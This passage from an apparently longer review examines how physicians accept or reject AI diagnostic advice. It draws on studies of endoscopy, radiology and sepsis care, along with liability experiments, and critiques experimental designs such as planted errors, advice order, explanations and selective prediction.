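This is the best evidence that physicians under-use AI by a fair standard, and it addresses the objection that rejecting advice may be reasonable. But it fits the label "averse" less well than it first appears. Radiologists can give the AI's prediction too little weight overall and still make too much of its agreement with them, because those who ignore the overlap treat the prediction as independent of their own reading, even when both rely on the same shadow in the image. The study also judged radiologists against an ideal reasoner, and a radiologist who falls short of that standard might give a colleague's opinion just as little weight.

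The professional forecasters in the experiments by Logg and colleagues relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, but they seem to have resisted advice in general. According to *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), a workshop report that summarises the experiments, these 70 national security professionals heavily discounted any advice they received.

People's confidence in their own judgment may explain their response to AI advice better than their opinions about algorithms do. In the experiment that *Learning from an Unknown DGP* reports, people gave the AI more weight the more accurate they believed it to be, and less weight the surer they were of their own first answer. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) likewise describes acceptance and rejection as depending largely on people's confidence in their own decisions, and proposes replacing the term "algorithm aversion"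 with "algorithm discretion". The new term also covers people who accept too much advice, and it leaves open whether a given rejection was a mistake. A physician who is sure of a correct answer should reject conflicting advice, and if the answer is wrong, the problem is overconfidence, which would arise with any adviser.

### Aversion as an explanation after the fact

Researchers often cite algorithm aversion at the end of a study to explain why physicians with access to a good AI did worse than the AI alone. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025) does this with data on Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can develop into cancer. The data came from an earlier trial in which 22 endoscopists from four countries, four of them experts in the condition, judged whether each of 96 examination videos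 showed neoplasia (cancerous or precancerous growth). They assessed the videos with and without an AI that marked suspicious areas with a heatmap. Tissue samples had established the correct answers.

The researchers counted 1,034 decisions. Grouping them by who was right gives the following picture.

| Endoscopist without AI | AI | Decisions | Right with AI support | Wrong with AI support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
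| Right | Right | 640 | 629 | 11 |
| Wrong | Right | 240 | 86 | 154 |
| Right | Wrong | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 84 | 5 | 79 |

In 165 decisions, or 16 percent, the endoscopist gave a wrong answer although the AI was right. Roser and colleagues list algorithm aversion as the most probable contributing factor in these decisions, but in their discussion they write more cautiously that it "possibly explained" the behaviour.

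The endoscopists did under-use the AI. Their unaided answer conflicted with the AI's in 310 decisions, and they kept their own answer in 204 of these, although the AI was right in 240. Always following the AI would have given the right answer in 880 of the 1,034 decisions, whereas the endoscopists got 770 right with its support. Roser and colleagues estimate that blind trust would have yielded about 16 percent more correct assessments. That figure leaves out the 55 decisions in which the endoscopist was right and the AI wrong. The net gain would have been nearer 11 percentage points, which is still large enough to need an explanation.

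Aversion is only one possible explanation. The endoscopists may have given too little weight to advice from any source, as the national security professionals did. The trial could not test this because it had no condition in which a colleague gave the same opinion. The display may also have put them off, since the AI's heatmap sometimes stayed steady and sometimes flickered over the same spot. The heatmap had been stable in 82 percent of cases where endoscopists changed a wrong answer to a right one, but in only 37.5 percent of cases where they changed a right answer to a wrong one. It was also often unstable when growths were missed. A flickering heatmap looks like uncertainty, so an endoscopist who discounts it is reacting to a real feature of the output.

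Some videos were also difficult. More than half of the endoscopists misjudged 10 of the 96, including several in which harmless surface irregularities may have mimicked disease. A heatmap without an explanation may not persuade an endoscopist who thinks the lesion looks harmless. In interviews afterwards, endoscopists often could not explain why they had disregarded the AI, except that it "did not feel right". Some said the video did not stay on the lesion or magnify it as they would have. The 16 who completed a survey viewed the AI favourably, rating the trustworthiness of its predictions at 3.81 out of 5 for videos without neoplasia and 3.44 for videos with it.

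The claim that experts were especially averse has even less support. Roser and colleagues base it on 11 decisions, five of them by experts, in which the endoscopist had been right without the AI but gave a wrong answer with it, even though the AI was also right. Experts who move away from a view that the AI shares are hardly preferring their own judgment to the AI's, and may only have seen the video differently the second time. A more relevant comparison is how often endoscopists switched to the right answer when they had been wrong and the AI was right. Experts did so in 16 of 57 decisions (28 percent) and non-experts in 70 of 183 (38 percent). This difference is in the direction the researchers suggest, but with only four experts it could easily be chance.

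The study also shows how the label depends on whether the AI was right. Roser and colleagues attributed an endoscopist's decision to aversion when the endoscopist kept a wrong answer against correct advice, and to over-reliance when the endoscopist gave up a right answer for wrong advice. The endoscopists switched to the AI's answer in 36 percent of the conflicts in which it was right and 29 percent of those in which it was wrong. They may have been doing much the same thing in both cases, switching about a third of the time because they had little idea when to give way.

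"Aversion" can serve as shorthand for physicians leaving useful advice unused, but it doesn't identify the cause, and the remedy depends on the cause. Roser and colleagues recommend training, explanations of the AI's output and a clearer interface. Training might help endoscopists who distrust algorithms, but if they ignored the advice because the heatmap flickered, the engineers should steady the heatmap or have the software state its uncertainty openly.

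### The cost of disagreeing

A physician may also accept or reject advice for reasons that have little to do with its quality, such as the prospect of being sued. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment that Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in *NEJM AI*. More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two invented malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain, and in the other, an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died. The researchers randomly assigned jurors to hear nothing about AI, to hear that an AI had also missed the abnormality, or to hear that an AI had found it. Some of those who heard about the AI also learned its error rate.

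The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but the jurors' verdicts varied with whether an AI was involved and what it had found. In the brain case, 56 percent sided with the patient when no AI was involved, and 50 percent did when the AI had also missed the bleeding. When the AI had found the bleeding, 72.9 percent sided with the patient, according to *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), a news report on this line of research. In the chest case, 78.7 percent sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer.

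Information about the AI's errors helped the radiologist. Half of the jurors who heard that the AI had also missed the bleeding sided with the patient, but only a third did if they also knew how often the AI's negative results were wrong. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume AI "gets everything perfect" and sympathise more with a radiologist who contradicts it once they know it makes mistakes. The radiologist's workflow also matters. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* covers a follow-up with the same hypothetical case, and Bettelheim reports that double-checking the AI's results could make a physician less likely to be held at fault.

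If radiologists respond to this risk, they have more reason to follow an alarm than to dismiss it, because dismissing a correct alarm may put them before a jury, while following a false one usually means ordering another scan. Bernstein is concerned about this kind of defensive medicine, which costs money and worries patients. An observer who saw only that radiologists accepted most of the AI's alarms might call them appreciative, even though some were protecting themselves from lawsuits.

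Treatment advice carries a similar risk, though it depends on what the AI recommends. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 US adults a story in which an AI recommended either standard or unusual treatment, the physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults and added 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The German physicians matter because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, not juries. In the story, a woman with ovarian cancer received either a standard or non-standard dose of chemotherapy. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful physicians could have made the same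 decision.

Rejecting an AI that recommended the standard dose always means giving a non-standard one, so the low ratings for that decision could reflect unease about the dose. Comparing physicians who gave the same dose with and against the AI's advice holds the dose constant. US adults rated a non-standard dose at 5.16 when the AI had recommended it and 4.74 when the physician had overruled the AI to give it. For the standard dose, the ratings were 5.45 and 5.03. Both doses were therefore rated about 0.4 points higher when the AI had recommended them. German physicians were more lenient overall, but they also rated a non-standard dose higher when the AI had recommended it, by about three-quarters of a point. Their ratings of the standard dose did not differ significantly with the AI's advice.

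Colleagues exert pressure in the other direction, against using AI. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) gave each of 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins one of three descriptions of a physician prescribing a new drug to a patient with diabetes. The prescription was the same in all three. The clinicians rated the physician's clinical skill at 5.93 out of 7 when the description didn't mention AI, 4.99 when the physician had used generative AI to verify the decision, and 3.79 when the physician had used it as the main aid in making the decision. Ratings of overall competence followed the same pattern. The same clinicians still rated generative AI as useful for making accurate assessments, and as more useful if their own institution customised it.

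Yang and colleagues tested a single case in one health system, with volunteers from a mailing list of about 4,000 clinicians. They did not test a version in which the physician asked a colleague for help. People sometimes think less of anyone who seeks advice, so part of the drop in ratings may have nothing to do with AI. Even so, losing two points out of seven in colleagues' ratings gives physicians another reason, besides patients' disapproval, to avoid AI or use it discreetly.

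*Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) uses a mathematical model to show how this pressure could produce aversion in unbiased people. Workers in the model forecast an uncertain outcome from their own private information and an algorithm's signal. Low-skill workers would forecast best by following the algorithm, but observers judge workers' ability partly by whether they follow or override it, and a worker who always follows may seem to have nothing to add. Low-skill workers therefore sometimes override the algorithm to protect their reputation, even though they know this will probably make the forecast worse. Their decisions would be classed as averse, although their opinion of the algorithm is accurate.

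These experiments tested jurors and peers, including physicians who judged a fictional colleague. None observed a physician making a decision with liability or reputation at stake, so the effect of these pressures on physicians' decisions is an inference. Tacconelli and colleagues warn that physicians do not mechanically adjust their treatment to expected liability, and suggest that liability influences them more indirectly, through hospital policies, professional guidance and insurers. Liability and reputation also cannot fully explain how physicians respond to AI advice. In the experiments by Vinas and colleagues, physicians answered anonymously about invented patients, so neither was at stake, but they still followed a worthless AI.

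But the inference is reasonable, and physicians' organisations take the legal risk seriously. In November 2026, according to Bettelheim, the American Medical Association called for laws that would shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. The two pressures may also affect the same physician differently depending on the system. The output of image software usually goes on record, where a lawyer can find it, while a physician can ask a language model a question without anyone knowing. The same physician would probably hesitate to overrule the first and keep quiet about using the second, a combination that neither "averse" nor "appreciative" describes.

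### What an average effect is good for

The labels are still useful, because a difference found in a randomised label test is real and can correct what people believe about algorithms. For example, according to *Measurement in AI Policy*, researchers had expected people to show aversion when forecasting romantic attraction, but Logg and colleagues found the opposite.

An average is also enough for some decisions. A hospital considering whether to buy an AI system needs a rough idea of how many of its physicians will use it, not how each of them will handle a particular scan. The 2020 review by Jussupow and colleagues helps with this by identifying conditions that make people more or less likely to prefer a human, including how well the algorithm performs, what people believe it can do, how much it acts on its own, how far humans are involved, and how expert the human alternative is. Expertise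 also mattered to the endoscopists in the Barrett's study. Of those who completed the survey, 87.5 percent recommended AI for inexperienced examiners, but only 56 percent recommended it for experts in the condition. A manufacturer could reasonably expect slower uptake in specialist centres.

Clinicians may also show aversion in its original, narrow sense. Strong and colleagues found studies in which clinicians' trust in a system fell sharply after they saw it make mistakes, even though its performance had stayed within the expected range. A hospital that introduces an AI with a known error rate should expect some physicians to give up on it after an early failure, and can warn them beforehand that failures will happen. Knowing that confidence tends to drop is enough to justify this warning, but judging whether a physician is wrong to overrule the AI requires looking at the case.

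## Designing an experiment with correct and incorrect advice

Researchers test whether physicians can tell correct advice from incorrect by giving them some of each on cases whose diagnosis is already known. Qazi and colleagues (2026), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, did this with 44 physicians in Pakistan. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written case histories, and could consult recommendations from the language model ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual medical references. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations for half of the physicians, and in none for the other half.

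*When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of these errors. The patient was a 55-year-old woman with drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and weakness that worsened during the day. Her blood test showed antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disorder of the connection between nerves and muscles. The altered recommendation gave the diagnosis as amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which is fatal, and cited an electrical test of the muscles that was not in the case history.

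Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group they came from. They gave points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, the final diagnosis and sensible next steps. Participants who received accurate advice averaged 84.9 percent, and those who received flawed advice averaged 73.3 percent. Qazi and colleagues attribute the difference to automation bias. Whether they are right depends on how the experiment was designed, starting with who took part.

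### Physicians and cases

All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a language model's answers. This makes the result more worrying, since it can't be explained by physicians not knowing that language models make mistakes. But as Bihorac points out, the experiment can't show how much the course helped, because everyone took it. To measure that, the researchers would have needed a randomly chosen group of physicians who didn't take the course.

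Experience can strongly affect how well physicians resist incorrect advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced gave the correct rating 19.8 percent of the time and the most experienced 45.5 percent. The average for a mixed group therefore depends on how experienced its members are. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) call their 48 participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. They found no effect of experience, although a sample of 48 could easily miss one.

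Researchers need cases with a correct answer they can defend. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) used the cases of 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure, a severe shortage of breath with several possible causes. They relied on diagnoses that multiple physicians had made by reviewing the patients' records afterwards. The right treatment is harder to establish, because several prescriptions may be reasonable. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* describes an intensive-care simulation in which physicians treated mannequins for sepsis and received safe or unsafe AI recommendations. The researchers first tested the six scenarios on other doctors, who agreed with the researchers' ratings of safe and unsafe 93 percent of the time.

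If the advice comes from a language model, the cases should also be unpublished, because the model may otherwise have been trained on the answers. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, used unpublished cases based on real patients.

Finally, the cases must be neither too easy nor too hard. If physicians diagnose nearly all of them correctly and with certainty, advice can't make much difference. If they diagnose almost none correctly, wrong advice can't lower their accuracy much. The second problem affects Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. They showed 153 primary care physicians photographs of skin conditions, with no medical history, and asked for up to three diagnoses in free text. Wrong AI predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy, but lowered that of lay people,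 who did a simpler task, by 15 to 21 percentage points. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* therefore describes expertise as a firewall.

But without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct only 11.5 percent of the time, so their average accuracy could fall by at most 11.5 percentage points. Lay people, who only had to tell a harmless mole from a melanoma, were correct 69.7 percent of the time without AI. The accuracy figures also would not have changed when a physician replaced one wrong diagnosis with a different wrong diagnosis from the AI.

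Xu and colleagues have better evidence from a comparison with 320 medical students who did the same task as the physicians. A larger share of the students than of the physicians were "deferential", meaning they never answered correctly when the AI was wrong. But this measure also depends on skill, because someone who rejects the AI's wrong diagnosis but can't find the right one also counts as deferential.

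### How many errors to plant, and what kind

Some experiments include only correct advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* did this to keep the study to a reasonable length, and lists it as a limitation. Without incorrect advice, researchers cannot tell whether a display helps people judge the advice or just persuades them to accept all of it.

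When an experiment includes wrong advice, the average result depends on how much of the advice is wrong. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave written cases of acute respiratory failure to 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or COPD was to be the cause. Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0 percent of the time. The standard predictions raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased ones lowered it by 11.3.

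Averaged over the six cases, AI lowered these clinicians' performance by about 4 points. That average is a poor guide to AI's effect in a hospital, because the researchers chose to include biased predictions in half of the cases. If only one case in 20 had a biased prediction, the same two effects would average out to a gain of about 2 points. The gain would disappear once biased predictions reached about a fifth of cases. Separate results for correct and incorrect advice are therefore more informative than a combined figure, which depends on how much incorrect advice the researchers chose to include.

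Qazi and colleagues also planted errors in the advice for three of the six cases, and their headline scores combine flawed and sound recommendations. If those scores average all six cases, and physicians in the flawed-advice group did as well as the others on the three cases with sound advice, they would have scored about 23 points lower on the three with flawed advice, compared with 12 points lower overall.

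Even this separation assumes that people respond to an error in the same way whether errors are common or rare, which may not be true. Participants who see many mistakes may start checking everything, so an experiment full of errors could underestimate how often physicians would miss a rare one. But researchers learn little about any individual from very few errors. In the chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, for example, each physician received only two wrong recommendations. Dratsch and colleagues planted 12 errors among 50 mammograms, which gave them more responses to errors per reader while keeping most of the suggestions correct.

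Researchers can also use a system's own mistakes. Xu and colleagues used their model's actual predictions and selected the photographs so that about four-fifths of the predictions were correct. Such errors are realistic, but they tend to occur on unusual cases. Xu and colleagues' AI performed poorly on atypical symptoms and unexpected features in the image. If physicians do worse when the AI is wrong, this may be because those patients are harder to diagnose with or without advice. Planting errors solves this problem when another group of physicians gets correct advice on the same patients, as in the experiment by Qazi and colleagues.

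A planted error must be plausible enough to tempt a physician but still detectable. Physicians could have caught the ALS recommendation by noticing either the antibodies or the missing muscle test, so the error tested whether they compared the advice with the case. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, the bias followed a rule. According to University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one of the models predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older. A clinician could catch a single error by reading the case carefully, but would be unlikely to recognise the rule behind it from three examples.

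### What participants know about the AI's accuracy

Physicians who know nothing about an AI's record have to guess how much to trust it, and their guesses will differ. Researchers can reduce this variation by telling participants how accurate the AI is or by letting them experience its accuracy. Dratsch and colleagues took the second approach, making the first 10 of the AI's 50 suggestions correct to establish its credibility.

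If the stated accuracy is much higher than the accuracy in the experiment, deferring to the AI is partly a reasonable response to false information. Participants in the COPD experiment, for example, had heard that the AI was right 90 percent of the time, but half of its advice was wrong. A mismatch makes sense if the experiment is meant to test whether physicians notice that a system has stopped working as promised.

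Schlicker and colleagues had participants listen to 40 recorded heart sounds through headphones and classify each as normal or abnormal. Each sound came with a recommendation from an AI that participants believed had been 96 percent accurate in testing. The recordings were divided into four blocks of ten, and the researchers edited the AI's recommendations so that 90 percent were correct in the first block, 60 percent in the second, 50 percent in the third and none in the fourth. In the last block, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong. Most of the AI's errors were false alarms, consistent with the error rates that participants had read about beforehand.

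Participants' accuracy after seeing the advice fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. Their trust in the system fell much less, from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned declining reliability without prompting. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said they had noticed the decline. Participants received no feedback on whether their answers were right, so the main evidence of a malfunction was that the AI's advice increasingly conflicted with what they heard. Many seem to have blamed themselves for the conflict. Among those who recorded an answer before seeing the advice, confidence in that first answer declined even though its accuracy did not.

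Because the blocks always came in the same order, tiredness or harder recordings might explain the decline. The researchers had tested the recordings beforehand to make the blocks about equally difficult. As a better safeguard, they had half of the participants answer before seeing any advice. The accuracy of these answers stayed about the same throughout, so participants had not become worse at listening. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the mismatched pictures in the last block from that of the useless advice. A sudden drop to 0 percent is also unlike most real malfunctions, which may be harder to notice.

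### Choosing the comparison

The flat line in the heart-sound experiment shows why researchers need to know how physicians perform without advice. Qazi and colleagues didn't measure this. In their registration document, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), they planned to give both groups AI recommendations and to include errors in only one group's. This design isolates the effect of the errors efficiently, because the two groups' advice is otherwise the same. But it can't show whether flawed advice made physicians perform worse than they would have with no advice.

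Suppose physicians score 75 percent without AI and 85 percent with accurate advice. Another group receives deliberately flawed advice on three of six cases, and its members recognise and ignore every error. They score 75 percent on those three cases and 85 percent on the other three, for an average of 80 percent. They score 5 percentage points lower than the accurate-advice group without having followed any wrong advice. Some of the difference between the groups is therefore due to the flawed-advice group receiving accurate advice on fewer cases, and attributing all of it to automation bias overstates the bias.

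Still, the flawed advice probably harmed physicians' performance. If the loss was concentrated in the three cases with flawed advice, physicians scored about 62 percent on those cases. US physicians in the experiment by Everett and colleagues scored 75 percent without AI under a very similar scoring scheme. This comparison is only a rough check, because the physicians differed and the cases may have too. A proper test would have needed a third group in Lahore working without AI.

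In Dratsch's mammogram study, inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was correct and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. These percentages don't show how many mammograms the radiologists would have rated correctly by themselves. That figure would lie between the two, or possibly outside that range.

One remedy is to add a separate group that receives no advice. In the trial reported in *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, 22 physicians in Japan read 16 case histories, 11 of them with an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses and 11 without. The list contained the correct diagnosis in eight cases and lacked it in the other eight. Comparing the two groups on each set of cases measures the benefit of a list that contains the correct diagnosis and the harm of one that lacks it. But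 with only 11 physicians in each group, one or two unusually good diagnosticians could distort the result.

Researchers can avoid that problem by comparing physicians with themselves. Jabbour and colleagues did this in 2023 by starting every clinician with two cases without AI. Because these cases came first, the clinicians had not yet learned anything from the AI or come to depend on it. However, practice or tiredness could also change their performance on later cases. That can't explain the main finding in this experiment, because the standard and biased predictions both came after the first two cases, and accuracy rose with the standard predictions but fell with the biased ones.

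Everett and colleagues compared the same physicians' answers to the same cases before and after AI advice. This design removes differences between patients and between physicians, but it also gives physicians a second look at each case, and some would have improved their answers without any AI. A fair test of the advice would include a group that reviews its answers with no new information.

Using an earlier experiment as the comparison can also mislead, because its participants may differ. Everett and colleagues credit the gains in their study to their customisation of GPT-4 for collaboration, partly because a 2024 trial with the same cases and scoring had found no significant benefit from the ordinary version. Physicians without AI scored about the same in both trials, which supports the comparison. However, 32 percent of the participants in the earlier trial were using generative AI for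 the first time, against 8 percent in the later one. Physicians who knew how to use a chatbot might have done better with the ordinary version too.

### Advice before or after the initial judgment

In a concurrent design, physicians see the advice together with the case. In a sequential design, they record an initial judgment, see the advice and then give a final decision. The concurrent design is closer to much of everyday practice, where the AI's output is often on the screen when the physician opens the scan. But it leaves no record of an initial judgment, as in the chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues. The sequential design provides that record, but it changes what physicians do by making them commit to an answer they might otherwise have left open.

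The COPD experiment also had a version in which participants saw the AI's answer before giving their own. Three later experiments that varied the order give less support than one might expect to the idea that answering first helps. Many researchers expect it to help because requiring an independent answer first is a form of cognitive forcing, a technique meant to keep people thinking for themselves, and should protect them from anchoring on the AI's answer.

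Everett and colleagues randomly assigned 70 US physicians, almost all in internal medicine, to two groups. One group entered the case into a customised GPT-4 and saw its analysis before giving their own. The other group first answered using conventional resources, such as medical databases and Google, and then pasted the case and their answers into the system. Both groups could see a summary of where the physician's and the AI's analyses agreed and disagreed. The group that saw the AI's analysis first scored 85 percent on average and the other group scored 82 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

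Order may still matter. The researchers designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, and their results are compatible with anything from an advantage of about 2 points for answering first to one of nearly 8 points for seeing the AI first. They also randomised whole sessions of up to five people, which left 27 physicians in one group and 43 in the other and made chance differences between the groups more likely. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher, a significant difference, though this was one of several secondary results.

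The larger problem is that the researchers did not plant errors in the AI's advice. The system scored 87 percent on its own, against 75 percent for physicians working without it, so physicians who anchored on its analysis usually benefited. Answering first is meant to protect physicians against wrong advice, and an experiment with mostly good advice can hardly test that protection. When physicians who had answered first saw the AI's analysis, their scores on diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12.

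Everett and colleagues also found that the order affected the advice itself. They checked 58 encounters, 29 from each group, to see whether the AI's supposedly independent list of diagnoses included all three of the physician's. It did in 48 percent of encounters when the system had received the physician's answers, and in 3 percent when it had not. The instructions had told the system to complete its own analysis before considering the physician's. The sample covered only two of the six cases, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance.

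Letting the AI see a physician's initial diagnoses is a serious problem for experiments on reliance. A physician who sees the AI list the same three diagnoses may take this as independent confirmation, even though the list partly reflects what the physician typed in. The researcher would then record confirming advice that the system might not have given otherwise. Researchers can avoid this by recording the initial judgment in a separate form and not passing it to the model. Generating the advice in advance also helps, because every participant then gets the same advice on a given case. In Everett's trial, the system sometimes gave different physicians different diagnoses for identical case histories.

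The heart-sound experiment did include wrong advice, and answering first did not help there either. Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before hearing the recording, and the other half classified the recording first. In the last block, where every recommendation was wrong, those who answered first were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the advice first. Schlicker and colleagues had predicted that answering first would make participants better at overriding bad advice. Perhaps participants came to doubt their own hearing when the AI repeatedly contradicted the answers they had just given. The mismatched pictures in that block make any explanation uncertain, but the result casts doubt on the belief that an independent first answer reliably protects physicians.

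Xu and colleagues addressed the problem of the second look by having every participant answer in two rounds. Some answered first with the AI's prediction and then with it hidden, and the others did the reverse. Final accuracy did not differ between the two orders. However, among physicians who got a written explanation from a language model, the share classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI came first. Columbia University presents this as the weak point in the physicians' firewall. The 153 physicians were divided into eight groups of about 19, so a difference of 19 points amounts to three or four people.

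The sequential design is still the better choice for studying how physicians respond, because researchers need the initial judgment to interpret the final decision. These experiments do not settle whether hospitals should make physicians answer before seeing the advice.

### Adding explanations

An explanation might help physicians catch an AI's mistakes by showing them what the prediction was based on. To test this, researchers have to give the same predictions with and without explanations, and some of the predictions have to be wrong.

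The 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues met both conditions. About half of the 457 clinicians saw only the AI's predictions, and the rest also saw a heatmap of the chest X-ray regions that had influenced those predictions. With the biased models, the heatmap sometimes highlighted something irrelevant, such as the low bone density of patients over 80. Clinicians who examined it critically could have realised that the model was responding to age instead of infection.

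Few seem to have done so. Biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them. The difference of about 2 points was not significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a slight worsening to a recovery of 7 points. A heatmap shows which region a model's prediction came from but not why that region mattered, and a bright patch over the chest may reassure someone who expects to find pneumonia there. Jabbour told the University of Michigan that the clinician has to understand "what the explanation is communicating".

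Later experiments with heatmaps have been no more encouraging. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with its predictions, and then with heatmaps as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 percent to 87.7 percent with the predictions and 88.5 percent with the heatmaps, but the second increase was not statistically significant. Because the heatmaps always came last, the experiment could only measure any improvement beyond that already seen with the predictions.

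Written explanations from language models may work differently, because they give reasons a physician can check. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested them on 101 US radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked without AI, while the other three groups received GPT-4's output as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who got the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than the control group and 7.2 points more accurate than those who got little or no explanation.

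Spitzer and colleagues' results give reason to doubt their conclusion that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. They had GPT-4 produce each format separately and kept its natural mistakes, so the formats differed in accuracy as well as in explanation. The step-by-step version was right for 80 percent of patients, the bare diagnosis for 75 percent, and the first diagnosis on the list for 65 percent. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from better advice. When the researchers looked only at patients for whom all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant effect, although this left fewer cases to compare. The step-by-step version still did better in a statistical model that adjusted for the accuracy of the advice.

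When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 in 30.4 percent of cases with step-by-step reasoning and in 30.6 percent with the bare diagnosis. If the reasoning had helped them spot errors, the first figure should have been lower. Radiologists who got the list agreed with its first diagnosis much more often when it was wrong, in 80.0 percent of cases. But the list was wrong on more patients than the other formats, so this may partly reflect differences between the patients. And since nobody recorded the radiologists' initial judgments, some may have reached the same wrong diagnosis on their own.

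In the skin-disease experiment, Xu and colleagues compared a prediction alone with three kinds of explanation: a heatmap, a set of similar images, and an account written by a language model. Here, by contrast, physicians' accuracy rose most with the prediction alone and least with the written account. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians performed best without an explanation, but the 8-point difference between the prediction alone and the written account could easily have been chance. The written account did bring physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy, a benefit that counting correct diagnoses would not have shown.

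Researchers testing whether explanations work should therefore keep the AI's diagnosis the same and vary only the explanation. They should also report results separately for cases where the diagnosis was wrong, because an explanation that makes correct advice more persuasive may do the same for incorrect advice. An overall accuracy figure will hide this if the AI is usually right.

### Withholding or flagging doubtful advice

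A system can withhold a doubtful prediction instead of explaining it, and leave the decision to the physician. Engineers call this selective prediction. They have mostly tested it by simulation, combining the AI's answers on some cases with answers that people had given without AI on the rest. This assumes that physicians who know the AI has withheld its prediction will decide as they would without AI.

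Jabbour and colleagues tested that assumption in 2025 with 259 clinicians in nine US states. Each clinician treated three patients with acute respiratory failure without AI, then six more with it. A patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, COPD, any combination of these, or none, and each condition had its own standard treatment. The AI gave a score from 0 to 100 for each condition. About half of the clinicians saw all of the scores. For the others, the system replaced every wrong score, and a few correct ones, with a message that it deferred to the clinician. Before starting the six cases with AI, these clinicians had to tick a box confirming that the message did not mean the patient was free of the condition.

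The results below cover the conditions on which the AI's prediction was wrong or withheld, and include the decisions clinicians made without AI on the same set.

| Clinicians' treatment decisions | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a condition the patient did not have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Failed to treat a condition the patient had | 31% | 41% | 42% |

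Withholding wrong predictions prevented the unnecessary treatments but not the missed ones. Diagnoses showed a similar trend. When a patient had the condition, a wrong prediction rated it unlikely, and clinicians missed the treatment about as often when they saw that prediction as when it was withheld. Many clinicians seem to have read a missing prediction as a negative one, despite having ticked the box. Jabbour and colleagues offer a second possibility, that the predictions still shown made the other conditions come to mind more easily. For example, a clinician might see a high score for heart failure next to a blank for pneumonia.

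Missed treatments were 11 points above the unaided baseline in the first column. Comparing only the two groups with AI would have hidden this increase and made withholding seem a clear success, since it reduced unnecessary treatments and left the number of missed ones practically unchanged. A simulation would have erred in the opposite direction by assuming that clinicians would return to 62 percent. They reached 55 percent, though the remaining gap in overall accuracy was not statistically significant.

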